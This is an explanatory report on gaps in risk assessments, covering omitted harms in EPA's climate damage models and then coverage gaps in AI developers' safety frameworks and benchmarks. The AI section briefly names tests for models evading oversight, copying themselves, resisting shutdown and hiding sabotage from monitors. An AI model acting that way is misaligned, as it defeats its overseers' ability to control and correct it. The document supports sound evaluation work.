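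EPA's coverage table gives each entry one of three grades: explicitly represented, partly or implicitly represented, or not yet incorporated. Besides impacts, it covers the physical changes that cause them and features of the method, such as feedbacks. Including the causes helps because a missing cause can remove harms from many sectors at once. The damage modules need only one climate input, global average temperature, so they capture changes in rainfall only to the extent that these track warming. That temperature reflects little of what the IPCC expects, which is more rain on land overall but also droughts that are more frequent, more severe and more widespread.

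EPA names many impacts that are absent from its sector-by-sector modules:

- demand for water, and the cost of providing safe drinking water
- loss of species and of services that ecosystems provide, such as pollination
- the productivity of livestock, fish farming and forestry
- the loss of historic and cultural sites
- effects that spread from one country to another through migration, security threats, tourism or broken supply chains

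Other impacts are partly included. The coastal estimates do not fully account for salt water seeping into farmland, lost tourism, more frequent storm surges, or the combined damage from surge and wind in a hurricane. Coverage of tipping points is also uneven. The sea-level models simulate the collapse of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, but EPA is less sure how well the climate module captures thawing permafrost or the death of the Amazon forest. That module leaves out methane frozen in the seabed.

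### What changed in nine years

Comparing the two inventories shows whether the gaps Howard found had closed. The table's right-hand column covers only the two modules that add up damage by sector. The third module may include some of these impacts through its underlying studies.

| Impact | Older models, 2014 | Newer sector modules, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity lost to heat | Absent | Included in one of the two |
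| Sudden, irreversible changes | Partly: PAGE allowed for one event costing 5 to 25 per cent of output | Partly: some extra warming, and the collapse of ice sheets |
| Malaria and dengue fever | Partly | Absent |
| Forestry | Partly: not fires or pests | Absent |
| Fresh water | Partly | Absent |
| Species and ecosystems | Partly | Absent |
| Migration | One model, from sea-level rise only | Effects across borders absent |
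| Fisheries and ocean acidification | Absent, or nearly so | Absent |
| Illness from wildfire smoke | Absent | Absent |
| Conflict | Absent | Absent |
| Lasting damage to economic growth | Absent, or nearly so | Absent |

The clearest gain is labour productivity. Most of the gaps that Howard considered serious remained, including conflict, ocean acidification and slower growth.

The middle of the table is more surprising, because the newer modules cover less there than the older models did. FUND had equations for malaria, dengue, diarrhoea, timber, fresh water, species loss and storms. The newer modules omit most of these, although they have far better evidence on the categories they keep. Dropping a weak estimate is defensible in a scientific model, but in a total it counts the harm as zero, which may be further from the truth. EPA describes the remaining gaps clearly but does not list which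 impacts its older models had covered. An assessor who updates a model should therefore also list what the old version covered and check for impacts that have disappeared.

### Why the reason for a gap matters

As the first section explained, an impact can go missing because nobody listed it, quantified it or monetised it. Identifying the missed step doesn't explain what prevented someone from completing it. *The missing risks of climate change* (Rising, Tedesco and colleagues, 2022) sorts missing risks into five classes according to this underlying reason.

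The first class of risks is missing because knowledge moves slowly between disciplines. For example, EPA cites a number of studies on how climate affects the spread of infectious disease, but nobody has yet fully connected them to projections of humidity and the length of transmission seasons, and then to a damage function. The remedy is to pay epidemiologists, climate scientists and economists to do this. Similarly, regional estimates of losses from ocean acidification exist, but somebody needs to extend them to the whole world.

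Other risks are missing because averages hide how impacts vary from place to place and from year to year. Pakistan's government estimated that the 2022 floods did $30 to $40 billion of damage, about 10 per cent of the country's output. Columbia Climate School's *Some of the Most Drastic Risks From Climate Change Are Routinely Excluded* (2022) explains that economic models ignore such seemingly one-off events and follow long-term trends instead. Including these risks requires finer detail. EPA describes one method that uses 26 large climate models to work out how rainfall in each place changes as the world warms, and applies the pattern to 10,000 simulated futures. Modellers would still need damage functions that use rainfall.

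A third class covers feedbacks and interactions between risks. DeFries and colleagues describe how melting ice from Greenland could disrupt the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. Heat would then build up in the Southern Ocean and speed the loss of ice from East Antarctica. Researchers have to model these changes together, because even careful studies of each one alone would not reveal their combined effect.

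Some risks are deeply uncertain, meaning that experts cannot agree on their probabilities or even on the right model. An increase in the number and length of wars is probably one of them. More data may not produce a reliable probability, so assessors have to use scenarios or state a judgement openly (a later section covers how). Leaving the risk out is also a judgement, and a poor one. DeFries and colleagues write that modellers who do so in effect give the risk a probability of zero while knowing that this is wrong.

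The last class is risks that nobody has identified yet, so it has no current examples. James Rising gave an idea of the scale when he told Columbia Climate School that even if governments cut emissions fast enough to aim for 2 °C, poorly understood feedbacks could double the warming and at least double the damage. In the DICE equation from the first section, doubling the warming would quadruple the damage. Research can't target unidentified risks directly, so the options are to keep monitoring for surprises and to leave a margin for them.

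One risk can fall into several classes. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation is deeply uncertain, but Columbia Climate School reports that models also typically exclude it because nobody has calculated the social and economic consequences. Filling that gap is partly a matter of getting economists to work on it. EPA's climate module already implicitly reflects the effect of a slowdown on temperature, but not the change in rainfall, which scientists expect to add to the damage. An inventory is more useful if it splits such a risk into its parts and records a reason for each. Splitting also helps with double counting. Rising and colleagues address that problem with a method for combining estimates and even speculations about missing risks while allowing for their dependence on one another.

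### How an inventory can mislead

A model can list a broad category of harm but count only a small part of it. Health is the largest source of damage in both of EPA's sector-by-sector modules, yet the only health effects they count are deaths linked to temperature and sea-level rise. They omit deaths from storms, wildfires and air pollution, and all nonfatal illness, including malnutrition and allergies. EPA's coverage table avoids this problem by splitting health into six rows, but its breakdown of results has a single "Health" line, which people are likely to quote. A good rule is to keep splitting an entry until "Does the model include this?" has a yes-or-no answer.

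A table that covers several models at once can also make it hard to see what one of them omits. EPA notes that its table gives a general indication across all three modules rather than a description of any one. DSCIM includes labour productivity but GIVE does not. Because EPA averages the modules' results, GIVE's implicit zero for labour lowers the average, and a reader who sees only that labour is covered would not know this.

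It is also tempting to count rows and treat the share covered as the share of damage captured. EPA reports a comparison that shows why this fails. With everything else held equal, GIVE's four categories gave a social cost of carbon of $185 a tonne for 2020, while the 2016 damage function from DICE gave $152. Yet the DICE function was supposed to cover more impacts, and it even included an extra 25 per cent for omitted ones. Better evidence on a few large impacts had mattered more than breadth. Howard reports that modellers leave out many small damages because they expect small omitted benefits to cancel them, and that researchers such as Tol want more work on the few categories that could be very large. (The next section looks at what some missing categories proved to be worth.)

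Links between impacts usually have no row of their own. A list of 20 impacts contains 190 possible pairs and far more combinations of three or four, too many to list. DeFries and colleagues suggest some that deserve attention: a coastal flood in a region where rivers are already flooding, a drought followed by a heatwave, and harvests failing in several major farming regions in the same year. They also describe longer chains, in which drought cuts food supplies, people move, and the pressure of migration leads to conflict. A practical solution is to add rows for a few severe outcomes, such as a global food shortage, and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause them.

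The reference list will have gaps too. *Looking for a Straw in a Haystack by Bridging the Cracks Between Individual Judgments* (2026) distinguishes the consequences that assessors know of or can conceive of from all the consequences that could occur. Surprises come from the consequences outside the first group. Using several lists helps only if different people made them, and in climate economics the same people have often worked on more than one. Rising, Tedesco and Stainforth wrote the 2022 classification with one other person, and they had also worked on the 2019 list with DeFries and colleagues, so the similarity of the two is weak evidence that either is complete. Both are also lists of risks, whereas Howard recorded benefits where he came across them.

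### The call for a global risk assessment

A more authoritative reference list may eventually exist. Stott, Lo and colleagues (2026) point out in *We need a global assessment of avoidable climate change risks* that no international body has ever commissioned a global assessment of climate risks. They argue that the IPCC, which assesses the evidence on climate change, concentrates on what scientists know with the greatest confidence. That leaves severe and uncertain risks, which damage models also tend to omit, without a thorough official review.

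They explain that people making predictions start with what is likely to happen and then consider how it would affect people, while those assessing risk start with what could do serious harm and then consider how likely it is. Risk assessors therefore choose a threshold of severity and estimate the chance of crossing it over time. For London, one such threshold is 5 metres of sea-level rise, a suggested limit to what flood defences could handle. In their "plausible worst case", which assumes that Antarctic ice cliffs collapse quickly, the sea passes that level by 2150. They add that nobody can yet calculate precise probabilities for such outcomes.

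This approach would help with two of the problems described above. Because it starts from outcomes, it includes cascades, so a food crisis is listed whatever combination of heat, damaged soils and lost pollinators causes it. It also includes impacts whose probability is unknown. Stott and colleagues suggest that the UN Secretary-General could appoint a council to do the work, or that a body such as the World Meteorological Organization could lead it, with updates perhaps every five years. Rowan Sutton, a co-author, acknowledges in the Met Office's *Global call to action* that political, economic and data-sharing barriers have so far hindered this work.

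Even a successful assessment would not list every effect a damage model should cover. Stott and colleagues want it to focus on the most severe risks and say the first edition need not be comprehensive. Anyone checking a model would still need other sources for moderate harms, which can add up to a large total, and for the benefits of warming.

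## What omitted climate damages proved to be worth

A coverage inventory lists the harms a model leaves out, but not how much they matter. The closest thing to an experiment is to run the model with and without one category of damage, keeping everything else the same. The difference in the social cost of carbon is what that category was worth in that model. Researchers have done this for only a few categories. Some additions lowered the total slightly, several raised it by a few per cent, and one raised an estimate for the United States by three quarters.

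### Labour in EPA's models

EPA publishes a breakdown of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030, at its middle discount rate and in 2020 dollars. It covers the two modules that add up damage by sector.

| Category | DSCIM | GIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $179 | $104 |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 |
| Labour productivity | $47 | no line |
| Agriculture | $4 | $103 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
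| Total | $233 | $219 |

Without its labour line, DSCIM's total would fall by a fifth, to $186 a tonne. Adding a labour line of the same size to GIVE would raise its total by 21 per cent, to $266. EPA's figure of $230 is the average of these two modules and a third module, which gives $238. Including labour in GIVE would raise that average to about $246, so GIVE's implicit zero for labour lowers EPA's figure by roughly $16 a tonne, or 7 per cent.

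This is arithmetic on published results, and rerunning the models would give somewhat different numbers. DSCIM's line items add up to $229 rather than $233, so the starting point is also approximate. Lost labour income also makes people in a model poorer, which changes the discount rate and what they would pay to avoid other harms. GIVE assumes the whole world can share the risk of unexpectedly high damage, while DSCIM assumes each small region bears much of its own. Sharing risk more widely lowers its cost, so DSCIM's $47 would probably shrink a little under GIVE's assumptions.

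Agriculture is a bigger problem. Both models include it, but their estimates differ by $99, more than twice the value of the labour line. Using DSCIM's agriculture figure would lower GIVE's total to $120, and using GIVE's figure would raise DSCIM's total to $332. Missing crops don't explain the difference, because DSCIM covers six crops to GIVE's four but estimates less damage. An assessor with limited time might learn more from finding out why the two estimates disagree than from filling another gap.

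The totals are only $14 apart because DSCIM's higher figures for health and labour offset its lower figure for agriculture. Two models can thus produce similar totals even when almost all their components differ, so similar totals are little evidence of whether either model is complete.

### Tipping points

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test of an omitted category in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*. They found 52 papers that modelled the economic effects of at least one tipping point. Many assumed a sudden loss of output, and only 21 had some basis in the physics. They used those 21 papers to rebuild the equations for eight tipping points inside a single model, then ran it 10,000 times with and without the tipping points.

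The expected social cost of carbon rose from $52.03 to $64.80 a tonne, or 24.5 per cent. They also added each tipping point separately:

| Tipping point added | Change in expected social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane escaping from the seabed | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| More variable Indian monsoon | +1.3% |
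| Death of the Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| Slowdown of the Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Changing reflectivity of ice and snow | −1.7% |
| All eight together | +24.5% |

The model's figure for the Amazon counts only the carbon that losing the forest would release, equal to about five years of emissions from fossil fuels and industry at current rates. It leaves out the lost species and everything else the forest provides, so the low figure does not show that losing the forest would hardly matter. An estimate added to fill a gap in a model can itself implicitly count some harms as zero.

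More than half of the total increase comes from seabed methane, which is among the least certain parts of the science. That tipping point adds between 4.1 and 49.2 per cent, depending on how much methane escapes.

The average also depends heavily on a few extreme runs. The median increase is 18.8 per cent, the 75th percentile is 22.5 per cent and the 99.5th is 132.2 per cent. The increase in the expected value is therefore larger than in three quarters of the runs, so an assessor who tested this category with a single typical run would have undervalued it. (EPA's summary of the study labels 22.5 per cent as the 25th percentile and 132.2 per cent as the 75th, which must be wrong because a 25th percentile cannot exceed the median.) When Dietz and colleagues raised η, the measure of aversion to risk and inequality, from 1.5 to 2, the expected increase rose to 58.2 per cent but the median rose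 only to 22.0 per cent.

When the uncertain assumptions were varied together, the expected increase in the social cost of carbon became 42.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from −0.3 to 186 per cent. The social cost of carbon at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs.

The study also gives rare evidence on how omitted harms interact. Adding up the separate effects of the eight tipping points gives the same 24.5 per cent as running them together, because some interactions raise damage and others reduce it. For the six harmful tipping points alone, the combined increase is 28.9 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for the sum of the separate effects. The interactions in this model are therefore small. The model covers 44 of the 56 possible links between the tipping points, and no links with harms such as conflict.

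Steve Keen and others objected in 2022 that the estimates could not be reconciled with the scientific literature. They challenged, among other things, the finding that the tipping points together reduce consumption by only about 1 per cent at 3 °C of warming and 1.4 per cent at 6 °C. Dietz, Rising and colleagues answered in *Reply to Keen et al* (2022) that those figures are the extra loss from tipping points, on top of the other damage from warming. They agreed that their numbers are "probable underestimates", since the literature still lacks some tipping points, some connections between them and some of their effects. Both sides therefore expect the true figure to be higher but disagree about how much.

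The same addition can raise the estimated damage by very different amounts in different models. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, added two of the eight, thawing permafrost and the death of the Amazon, to models of damage within the United States. (Most of them work at EPA, but the paper does not represent the agency's views.) The social cost of carbon rose by 9 per cent in GIVE and by 50 per cent in DSCIM, likely because damage climbs more steeply with temperature in DSCIM. Applying a percentage from one model to another therefore requires checking how steeply damage climbs in each.

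### Wildfire smoke

Howard's 2014 inventory and EPA's 2023 inventory both found that the models left out illness and death from wildfire smoke. Researchers have since estimated part of that harm for the United States.

Warming dries out vegetation and lengthens the fire season. Fires produce fine particles, which wind carries to populated areas, and some people there die earlier as a result. Minghao Qiu and colleagues (2026) turned this chain into a damage function. They controlled for temperature when estimating the deaths, so that the result would exclude people killed by the heat itself.

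Kopits and colleagues put this function into GIVE. For emissions in 2030 at the middle discount rate, GIVE's four existing categories of damage within the United States came to $24 a tonne. Smoke deaths added $18, an increase of 75 per cent. This omitted harm was nearly as large as the $21 that GIVE attributes to all deaths from heat and cold in the country.

The $18 estimate leaves out burnt houses, firefighting costs, nonfatal illness, and the carbon that fires release. It may also be too high or too low because researchers can only partly model how climate change affects fire, even in the United States.

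FrEDI, a model that EPA built for the United States alone, covers 22 categories of damage, including buckled railway tracks, violent crime, Valley fever and lost snowmobiling. Its total is $36 a tonne, only $12 more than GIVE's. The models differ in other ways too, so the $12 can't be attributed to the extra categories alone. Still, one large missing category appears to have mattered more than many small ones.

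FrEDI already includes some smoke deaths from fires in the western states, so adding the full $18 to its total would count those deaths twice. Adding it to GIVE's total avoids this problem because GIVE had no estimate of smoke damages.

### Species and oceans

The effect of new biodiversity estimates depends on what a model already counted. In *Accounting for Biodiversity Costs from Climate Change in Integrated Assessment Models*, Kaushal and Navrud (2023) updated two estimates in FUND, which already included species loss. They used a recent global assessment to update how many species warming would eliminate, and a Delphi study, which collects expert judgements in rounds, to update what households would pay to prevent those losses. EPA reports that the social cost of carbon for 2010 rose by about $10 in 1995 dollars, or 20 per cent.

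That 20 per cent increase comes from revising a category. The earlier estimate already counted some loss of species, so the category as a whole is worth more than the increase.

Wingenroth, Prest and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for Biodiversity Loss Raises the Social Cost of CO2*, estimated a category of damage that recent updates of the social cost of carbon had left out. They valued only what people would pay to know that species survive, apart from any use people make of them. They found that this added $8 a tonne, about as much as the worldwide cost of energy use adds and more than the loss of coastal infrastructure to rising seas. It would increase GIVE's total of $219 by about 4 per cent.

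The two results look far apart, although the second study borrowed the form of its species equation from FUND and part of its valuation from the first study. Much of the difference comes from the size of the total to which each study added the harm. An extra $10 is 20% of a $50 total but less than 5% of a total above $200. Dollar amounts are easier to compare than percentages if they refer to the same year's emissions and use the same prices and discount rate, but the amounts in these two studies don't meet those conditions.

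Neither study values the practical services that species provide, such as pollination. Damage to the ocean, a broader category, could be worth much more. Kopits and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature Climate Change* by Bernardo Bastien-Olvera and others, which reports that counting this damage nearly doubles the social cost of carbon. Ocean acidification and fisheries were among the gaps remaining in both inventories.

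### Additions that lowered the estimate

Including energy damages raises GIVE's total but slightly lowers DSCIM's, so whether omitting them understates or overstates the total can depend on which estimate is used.

Two of the eight tipping points, including the loss of reflective ice and snow, also reduced the total. Standard estimates of climate sensitivity already include the warming from this loss, but they treat the effect as constant. It actually weakens as less ice and snow remain to melt. Modelling this weakening raises temperatures at first but lowers them in the long run, which corrects an existing overestimate and reduces the social cost of carbon by 1.7 per cent.

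The other is the slowdown of the Atlantic circulation, which would cool some countries, especially the large economies of north-western Europe, and so spare them part of the damage from warming. The reduction was between 0.7 and 5.7 per cent in every scenario that Dietz and colleagues tried.

Later work found effects that reduce this benefit. In a conference abstract, Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026) used new climate simulations to confirm that the temperature changes from a weaker Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) lower the social cost of carbon. They found that the whole reduction comes from cooler global average temperatures, while the uneven pattern of the cooling increases damage. *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake* (2025) reports that a weaker circulation also makes the ocean absorb less carbon dioxide, which raises the social cost of carbon. The increase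 is about 1 per cent, according to *Weakening Ocean Current Patterns Reduce Global Carbon Uptake, Costing Trillions of Dollars*, a summary from the climate advocacy network ICCI.

ICCI concludes that a weaker circulation would be a net cost. This seems premature, since a 1 per cent increase would not quite cancel the 1.4 per cent reduction in the main estimate by Dietz and colleagues. Changes in rainfall and marine life are still not counted, and both would probably add to the harm. The total for this tipping point is small enough that each newly counted effect could reverse its sign.

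### Which gaps get filled

The average increase across these results is not a reliable guide to the damages still missing, because researchers did not pick the categories at random. They estimated the ones for which they had data and a way to use it. Smoke deaths have an estimate for the United States partly because models of fire under climate change are worse for the rest of the world. The eight tipping points are the ones that already had usable equations, and conflict, as the inventories showed, has no entry.

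The harms still left out may be worse than those now counted, since disasters are hard to measure. But researchers also have reason to start with harms they expect to be large. Smoke attracted attention after fires had become a major source of air pollution in parts of the country, and it is unlikely that every neglected category would add 75 per cent. Studies that find a negligible effect may also be harder to publish.

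Kopits and colleagues list research on kidney disease, learning in schools, deaths after floods, contaminated drinking water, mental health and violent crime. Nobody has yet turned most of it into damage functions. These gaps are more likely to close soon than gaps where there is no evidence to convert.

### Measuring the whole economy at once

Economists can also estimate climate damages without choosing categories, by comparing hotter and cooler years in many countries to estimate how temperature affects gross domestic product (GDP). If heat slows a factory, breaks a power line and spoils a harvest, the combined loss appears in GDP whether or not anyone listed those harms.

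An influential early version, by Marshall Burke and two co-authors (2015), has roughly this form:

growth in income per person = β₁T + β₂T² + effects of rainfall, country and year

Here T is a country's average temperature in a given year, and the data determine the two coefficients. The squared term lets warming help cold countries and harm hot ones. They estimate that output peaks at an average temperature of about 13 °C.

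Such studies can test a damage model's assumptions of zero harm. In 1991 Nordhaus classed manufacturing and most services as activities on which climate would have a negligible effect. Sebastian Acevedo and colleagues (2020) found that higher temperatures reduced manufacturing output but had no detectable effect on services. On this evidence, Nordhaus was wrong about manufacturing but may have been right about services, at least for the kinds of weather countries have already experienced.

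The studies disagree most about how long the harm lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a permanent rise in temperature makes output 0.1 per cent lower than it would have been. If the effect stops there, output will still be 0.1 per cent lower in 70 years. If the higher temperature instead takes 0.1 percentage points off growth every year, output will be nearly 7 per cent lower by then, and the gap will keep widening. Both inventories omitted this lasting damage to growth, so the studies indicate how large the omitted damage might be.

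Kopits and colleagues compared eight of these studies by feeding the same projections of population, income, emissions and climate into each study's equations and applying the same discounting. The published losses were hard to compare directly because the studies used different temperature records, starting years and climate projections.

In the study by Burke and his co-authors, where the effects on growth are permanent, the United States loses 16.5 per cent of GDP in 2100, and a tonne emitted in 2030 does about $1,000 of damage to the country. In the other seven studies, where the economy recovers at least partly, the losses are 0.4 to 3.4 per cent and the damage is $10 to $65 a tonne, with an average of about $30.

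The evidence now favours the lower figures. Recent studies, which use more flexible methods, tend to find that a hot year reduces output for several years but not permanently. Ishan Nath and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the spread of technology between countries, which stops a hot country from falling ever further behind. Their result is still the highest of the seven, at $65, because the loss grows in the first years and then fades slowly. A model can therefore omit a substantial harm even if the extreme version of that harm is wrong.

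The eight estimates do not include a prominent whole-economy estimate that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* in 2024 and later retracted. Assessments that still rely on its figures therefore need revising.

### Combining the two kinds of estimate

The comparison gives a rough idea of how much market damage the enumerative models miss. They put market damage within the United States at about $2 a tonne in GIVE, $4 in DSCIM and $7 in FrEDI. All seven of the lower GDP-based estimates are higher than these. Kopits and colleagues infer that the enumerative models don't fully represent market damage. The inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on which GDP study is right. FrEDI's estimate is only $3 below the lowest GDP-based one, a small gap given the uncertainty in both, but it is $58 below that of Nath and colleagues.

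Whole-economy studies also implicitly count some harms as zero. GDP does not include the value of a life, a species or an hour of leisure. It counts spending on sea walls and air purifiers as output, although people would be better off not needing them. The studies also rely on past weather data, so they cannot reflect the collapse of an ice sheet or any other change outside that record. Annual averages for whole countries can miss heatwaves and storms. Because each result is a single number, nobody can trace it to particular harms. The National Academies advised against this approach in 2017, partly for that reason and partly because it neglects non-market damage.

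Adding a GDP-based estimate to the full total from an enumerative model would count lost crops, energy costs and lost labour twice. It is safer to replace the model's market damages with the GDP-based estimate and keep its non-market damages. Kopits and colleagues did this with two non-market harms, deaths from heat and cold and deaths from smoke. They used only the five GDP studies whose methods best trace how the loss develops over time, and got a total of $46 to $99 a tonne.

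On their own, the two kinds of deaths are worth $21 and $18, or $39 together. Combined with the GDP losses estimated by Nath and colleagues, they are worth only $34, because people made poorer by those losses can pay less to reduce their risk of dying. The total is therefore $99 rather than $104.

*Economic Damages from Climate Change to U.S. Populations* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gave a range of $31 to $85 with only deaths from heat and cold included. Subtracting that range from the new one would not isolate the value of harm from smoke, because other inputs and methods may also have changed between versions.

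These U.S. figures leave out harm to people elsewhere, which is most of the damage. GIVE's total is $24 a tonne for the United States and $219 for the world. The U.S. figures also leave out how disasters abroad affect Americans through trade, migration and war. Kopits and colleagues suggest that damage from large rises in sea level could be added to a GDP-based estimate without much double counting, even though it includes damage to property with a market value. Nothing on that scale has happened in the years the GDP studies cover.

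## Finding what an AI risk assessment leaves out

A developer's rating of an AI model, such as "low risk", is based only on the harms the developer assessed. As the first section explained, an unassessed harm affects that rating in the same way as a harm for which the model passed every test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports evaluations of the model under the company's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. They cover three areas: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and "high-stakes misalignment risks", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The card's overall conclusion, which applies to these three areas, is that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier of capability beyond Anthropic's most capable model.

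The conclusion also relies on a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Relying on the earlier assessment is a sensible way to avoid repeating work if that assessment was complete, but any harm it left out will be missing from the new one too, much as the gap for fisheries passed from one climate model to the next.

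An AI risk assessment can leave out a harm at three stages, and researchers have audited all three. The developer may not track the harm in its framework, may have no test for it, or may not mention it in the published report.

### Twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

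Nine of the 12 developers tracked between two and four kinds of risk. The most common were cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind was the only developer to cover all four. Most developers did not explain why they left out a category, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for giving reasons.

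The lowest scores, between 0 and 10 per cent for all 12 developers, were for finding risks that nobody has listed yet. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". No developer described a process intended to discover a new category of risk.

These scores measure only written commitments. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work that did not appear in its current framework. The near-zero scores therefore show that developers had not committed to looking for unknown risks, though they may still have been looking.

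The scores also depend on the criteria. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5 and 20 per cent because it considered more than the frameworks. The study also discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The findings about which risks each developer tracks are more reliable than the ranking, since anyone can check them against the published documents.

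Some developers had published no framework to audit, so for them every category was missing from the public record. Six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made that promise nor published a framework.

### What has changed since the audit

The scores describe the policies as they stood at the time. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and the company released version 3 in February 2026.

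A later revision shows that a category can be narrowed without being removed from the list. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy narrows its description of the threat from new biological and chemical weapons. The description used to cover a model that could significantly help people who want to cause harm, but now covers only a model that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" of the kind that world-leading specialists have. He calls this a weakening, and objects that Anthropic calls it a clarification in the system card but a revision in the policy itself.

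Whether the change matters depends on what stops people from making such weapons. If the only obstacle is a shortage of top experts, the narrower definition leaves out little. If a model could help in other ways, such as speeding up the work of a competent team, that help now counts as zero for this threshold. An audit that only counts categories would miss the change, so an assessor should compare both the headings and the definitions in successive versions.

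xAI provides another example, although it predates the audit's publication. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues add that its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. All 12 developers also scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, so a verdict of "low" often has no stated limit behind it.

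### What the public benchmarks test

A developer can track a risk without having a test for it. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues looked for such gaps by comparing public benchmarks with the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act (*Bench-2-CoP*, August 2025). They listed 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and 9 propensities (things it tends to do) from the Code.

The researchers selected six benchmarks, five of them commonly used by large developers, with 194,955 questions in total. Reading every question would have taken people too long, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assign the questions to the categories. They first tested it on 597 questions that experts had labelled, and its labels agreed substantially with the experts' labels.

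More than 100,000 questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, which means presenting false information as fact. There were 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 5 on autonomy. Five categories had no questions at all:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- automated AI research
- collusion with other AI systems
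- conflict or failed coordination with other AI systems

The labels make some categories look better covered than they are. The researchers linked 844 questions to loss of control, but all except 31 came under misalignment, and those 813 mostly tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Harmful manipulation appears to have 88 per cent coverage, mainly because the researchers counted questions about hallucination and bias towards it. Only 642 questions tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

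The zeros apply to these six benchmarks, and the choice of benchmarks affected the results. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, which they judged less relevant to safety. They also left out tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. The figure of 17 questions on weapons is therefore a poor measure of how much biological testing those two companies did.

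An audit of this kind misses private tests. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers commission specialised evaluations, often confidential, from organisations such as METR and Apollo, but argue that confidential work cannot serve as public evidence of compliance. That is a fair point about accountability, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that developers are "flying blind". An assessor should record "no public test found" rather than "not tested", which would often be a guess.

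### Questions measure attention, not risk

A large number of questions on a subject shows that it has attracted attention, perhaps because questions about it are easy to write. The number doesn't measure how dangerous the subject is, or even how well it has been tested. One demanding exercise in which a model tries to copy itself to another computer could reveal more about self-replication than 10,000 multiple-choice questions.

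Scores can mislead in a similar way. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, illustrate this with the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused harmful requests. They multiply the share of requests it did not refuse by how often people make such requests in real conversations:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

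Two of the four results printed in their paper do not follow from this formula. The last column below recalculates all four.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

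All four refusal rates are above 80 per cent, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. The calculation still leaves out severity. One answer that encourages self-harm could matter more than hundreds of sexual answers, so the last column does not rank the categories by harm either.

### Few tests look for the unexpected

The same paper reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and sorts them by how well researchers understood the risks. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) test only for predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 look for new variations of risks that researchers already understand. Five cover problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data.

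Only two benchmarks could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour. In one, researchers used language models to write new tests, which exposed unexpected failures. The other placed several models together and revealed problems such as herding, in which the models follow one another.

The low number is partly a result of the format, since fixed tests are useful for comparing models on known problems but poorly suited to discovering new ones. Open-ended work is better for discovery, but the 12 frameworks scored between 0 and 10 per cent on it. The public evidence therefore gives little reason to believe that anyone would notice a new kind of harm before release.

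### Tests of AI agents

Gaps in ordinary benchmarks may be less serious if other tests fill them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 benchmarks against ten categories of risk. AI agents can act as well as write, for instance by running code, sending emails or using a website.

Six of the 40 benchmarks focus mainly on autonomy and control, and they cover several subjects that the six general benchmarks had no questions about. RepliBench, for example, has 86 tasks that test whether an agent could copy itself and keep running elsewhere. Another benchmark tests whether models resist being shut down, and a third tests whether they can carry out hidden sabotage while someone monitors them. Public tests of evading oversight and self-replication therefore exist, but the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues selected did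 not contain them.

No benchmark focuses mainly on robustness, although seven touch on it. Robustness failures include an agent acting on invented information or making an early mistake that spreads through later steps. Li and colleagues also found no test for whether an agent loses a safety instruction, such as "ask before deleting anything", which may happen when its working memory fills up and its software summarises what came before.

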